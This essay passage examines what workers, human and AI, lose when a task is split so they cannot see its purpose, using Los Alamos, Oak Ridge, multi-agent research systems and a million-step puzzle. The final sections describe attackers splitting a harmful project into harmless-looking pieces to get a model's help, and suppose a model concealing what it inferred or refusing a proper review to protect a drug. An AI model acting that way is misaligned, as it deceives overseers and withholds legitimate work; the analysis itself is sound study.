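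Not knowing the purpose of a task is different from not seeing all of the material. A translator who sees only one word lacks the rest of the sentence. With the whole sentence, the translator could do most of the job without knowing why somebody wants it translated, though it would help to know whether the text was a contract or a joke. Cutting up the material to hide the purpose, as in the experiment with photographs of heads, can leave workers without either.

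Ought's experiments with people show another drawback of short, isolated turns. Participants worked on a problem for ten minutes each and left notes for whoever came next. They spent some of the later turns cleaning up these notes and writing out clear next steps, and some problems seemed too much for anyone to solve within ten minutes. The longer the notes take to read, the less time remains for the problem, and if reading takes all ten minutes, the work stops. A language model would lose less time because it reads much faster, but it would still miss whatever earlier workers had understood and not written down. The experiments do not show how much of the difficulty came from not knowing a purpose.

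### A computing group at Los Alamos

A wartime case comes closer to isolating the effect of knowing the purpose, because many of the same people did the same job before and after they learned what it was for. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes a group at the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The group used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. Each problem was a pack of cards that went from machine to machine, and one machine added, another multiplied and so on. The Army had picked young men with a talent for engineering to run the machines, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant.

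When Feynman took over, the group had finished three problems in nine months. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission for him to give the men a lecture about the project. Feynman recalls a "complete transformation". The men started working at night without supervision, improved the procedure and invented several of the programs the group used. They completed nine problems in the next three months, which is nine times the earlier rate (Feynman says nearly ten).

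Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, confirms that the group sped up, from less than one problem a month to 12 between April and July 1945, which is also three a month. But Archer relies on a volume of reminiscences for the effect of the lecture, so he does not independently confirm Feynman's explanation. He also says the lecture was only "probably" in April 1945, after a month in which the group had finished nothing.

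Several other things changed at about the same time. Specially built multiplying machines came into use in November 1944. Stanley Frankel, who had set up the system, had stopped supervising anyone because he was busy making a machine print tables of arctangents, and he left the group in January 1945. The group also began to run up to three problems at once, with cards of a different colour for each, so that machines no longer stood idle. Archer calls this a major part of the speed-up. If running three problems at once tripled the output, everything else together would have to account for another factor of three. But the men may have found better ways to use the machines partly because they now cared about the result, so it is hard to separate the lecture's effect from the rest.

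Feynman's account is also one man's recollection, told long afterwards to entertain an audience. He remembers the operators as clever boys from high school. But Archer's list includes members of the Women's Army Corps, and Archer says the Army recruited for the men's unit at universities and colleges.

One episode suggests how knowing more helped. Shortly before the first bomb test, the group had about a month to finish a calculation that normally took longer. A mistake on one card spread to a few neighbouring cards in each cycle. The operators noticed this and ran a separate pack of ten cards from around the mistake, which went through the machines faster than the full pack of 50. They could then correct the full pack without stopping it. To do this, they had to understand how the whole calculation fitted together and be free to change the procedure.

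A worker that answers one subtask and then disappears might interpret its question better if it knew the purpose, but it couldn't redesign the work or improve with practice, as the workers at Los Alamos did. The gain at Los Alamos is therefore a poor guide to what the regulator would gain by telling each worker about the drug review.

Some work at Los Alamos also went well when workers knew little beyond their own part. Before the IBM machines arrived, women with desk calculators tested the procedure by hand. Each did a single operation, such as cubing a number, and passed the card on. Feynman says this was far faster than having each person do every step, and that it matched the speed he expected from the machines. The Nuclear Museum says Geoffrey Chew did calculations for the mathematician John von Neumann and drew curves from the results without understanding the purpose of the equations.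 Workers may need to know only their own part when somebody else has worked out every step in advance.

### Subagents with vague instructions

Current AI systems often divide work in a similar way. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead model that plans how to answer a question, then creates subagents, either copies of itself or smaller models, to each search for part of the answer. At first, the lead model could give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

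The company concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, advice about tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. These instructions need not include the purpose of the whole task. The instruction could have specified the year 2025 without explaining whether the answer was for an investor, a journalist or a carmaker. Much of what the overly short instructions left out was therefore ordinary detail.

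But knowing the purpose can make up for missing detail. A subagent that knew the answer was for an investor deciding what to buy this month would have had good reason to ignore 2021, even without being given a date. Whoever writes the subtask must either explain the purpose or foresee every choice that depends on it, and a long list of specifications may well reveal the purpose anyway.

The same account reports that a lead model with subagents did 90.2% better than a single model on the company's own test of research tasks. The divided system also did much more work, so this result does not show that little is lost by dividing a task. Systems of this kind use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and in a separate test of web searching, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic found these systems a poor fit for tasks where all the agents need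 the same context or depend heavily on one another, and says most programming has fewer parts that can be done separately than research does.

The models in that system date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may handle vague instructions better. If they do, one reason would be that they are better at guessing what the person giving the instruction wants. Better guessing improves the quality of divided work, but the argument from ignorance depends on workers lacking that ability.

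### A million steps without an error

A later result seems to show that a very narrow view need not do any harm. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle among more than a million workers. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. For each move, fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, received the previous move and the current position of the disks and returned the next move and the new position.

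The system as a whole made no errors, but individual workers got about one answer in a thousand wrong. That error rate would normally make an attempt fail long before the end. The researchers therefore collected answers to each subtask from several copies of the model until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model was more likely to produce them when its reasoning had gone wrong.

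Suppose that a worker gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

If p is 0.999, requiring a two-vote lead would give about a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error. Requiring a three-vote lead would raise this to about 99.9%.

These workers knew a good deal about the whole task, however. Every prompt included the rules, the goal of moving the entire stack to the third peg, and a complete strategy for choosing the next move. The workers lacked the history of moves before the last one. The experiment shows that a worker can do without a long history if the current position contains everything that matters, but it does not test workers that do not know the purpose.

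Voting also worked because the puzzle's strategy allows only one correct move at each step, so a program can count identical answers as votes. It also helped that the researchers knew the strategy in advance, so the workers did not need to discover it, and that the workers' mistakes were mostly independent. When the model answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, it never got a step wrong both times. One step in the full run still needed 18 rounds of voting, because some copies kept misreading which disk was on top of a peg.

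Voting cannot supply information that every voter lacks. If a missing piece of context makes the wrong reading more likely than the right one, voting makes the result worse. When each worker is right 40% of the time, a vote that continues until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time. A hundred copies of a translator given only the word *avocat* may all translate it as "lawyer" even when the text is a recipe.

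Meyerson and colleagues say that their experiment concerns carrying out a plan rather than devising one, and that nobody yet knows which important tasks are hard to split up so finely. In a smaller trial, they let models decide how to split up multiplications. Voting raised the success rate to 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and about 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers. Multiplication has exact answers too, unlike the question of whether a drug's benefits justify its risks.

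They also suggest that tiny subtasks would make AI systems safer, because each model would have a strictly limited view of the world and it would be harder for models to collude. The puzzle could not test this because the workers had no reason to prefer one outcome over another, and their prompts told them what the whole task was.

### Dangers that nobody knew to look for

A worker that doesn't know the purpose may also fail to notice that something is about to go badly wrong. Feynman gives an example from Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated uranium for the atomic bomb. Senior staff there knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, while those below them did not know what the work was, and the Army wanted to keep it that way.

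The first sign of trouble was that the staff at Oak Ridge never managed to measure correctly how much of the explosive form of uranium a sample contained, even with instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing. There he saw people wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water. When they told him they would handle the purified uranium the same way, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

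The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and it reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective at splitting uranium. Feynman recalled that less than a hundredth as much uranium could start a reaction in water, releasing enough radiation to kill the people nearby. People at Los Alamos knew about slow neutrons and people at Oak Ridge knew about the containers, but nobody could recognise the danger without knowing both.

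Feynman then inspected the plant and found that conditions there were worse than Segrè had thought. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the wall. When Feynman returned to explain the problem, the colonel in charge wanted him to give the staff safety rules without telling them how neutrons work. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed to let him explain, and the engineers set up groups to make their own calculations and redesign the plant.

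Rules alone might have failed, because a rule to spread out the boxes within each room would not have protected anyone from boxes in the next one. The regulator could likewise tell its workers which side effects to report, but it would have to think of them all beforehand. Suppose a worker is asked whether a page of a doctor's notes mentions a heart attack. The page doesn't, but it describes three patients who developed jaundice soon after starting the drug. An honest worker that knows only its question would answer "no". If it knew that the regulator was reviewing the drug's safety, it would probably mention the jaundice too.

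Segrè's visit also suggests a partial remedy. The Army could discover the danger without telling everyone everything, because one person who knew about the bomb could walk through the plant and look. Similarly, a trusted person who knew the purpose of the drug review could read a sample of the subtasks along with the material behind them. That would catch common problems but could easily miss something that appeared in only one doctor's notes.

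### Work that people might have refused

Workers who don't know the purpose also can't decide whether they want to contribute to it. Feynman refused to join the bomb project when a colleague told him about it, then changed his mind after thinking about what would happen if Germany built a bomb first. The lower-level staff at Oak Ridge never had the chance to make that decision.

Online work has made it easier to keep workers from knowing the purpose of their tasks. In 2019, The Intercept reported that Google had used crowd workers to label images for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage, and that the workers did not know what the labels were for. A worker can outline cars and buildings in photographs well without knowing whether the results will be used for delivery vans or drone strikes. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, had warned about a decade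 earlier that organising work this way leaves people unable to judge whether what they are helping to do is moral. He imagined a government paying strangers to match photographs of protesters with pictures of its citizens, with the task presented as a harmless puzzle about faces.

People who learn the purpose do not always object. The young men in the computing group were excited to learn that they were helping to fight a war, and they worked harder. Telling workers the purpose lets them refuse, and whether this makes a project safer depends on the project and the workers' judgement. A sound objection could stop the regulator from making a serious mistake, but a worker that wanted to protect the drug could also refuse to help with a proper review.

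### When a model does not object

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its models had helped with a harmful project whose separate parts looked harmless. This is a clear case of the loss Zittrain described, since a model that would have refused the whole project might still carry out its parts. It is also the best evidence so far that a capable model can fail to infer the purpose from a small piece, but a model's failure to object has at least three possible explanations.

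The model may have been unable to infer the purpose from what it saw. If so, its narrow view did keep it ignorant, and the regulator could hope for the same effect with a drug review. The model may instead have been able to infer the purpose but never tried, since a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted. That ignorance is fragile, because any worker with a reason to wonder about the purpose might try to work it out. Or the model may have inferred the purpose and carried on anyway, in which case seeing only a small piece did not keep it ignorant.

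Researchers could partly separate these explanations by giving the same model the same pieces and asking what they were for. A correct guess would show that the pieces contained enough information to infer the purpose, but not that the model had used it the first time. A wrong guess or a claim not to know would be harder to interpret, because the model might be concealing what it had inferred. Researchers could also look for signs of the purpose in the model's internal activity, as they have done for signs that a model suspects it is being tested.

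Even if the model could not infer the purpose, the result might not carry over to the regulator's workers. Somebody who wants help with a harmful project can choose pieces that look innocent and try again when a model refuses, whereas the regulator has to ask the questions its decision depends on, however revealing they are. A worker that hopes to keep the drug on sale also has a motive to think about how its answer will be used, which a model merely trying to complete its task may lack.
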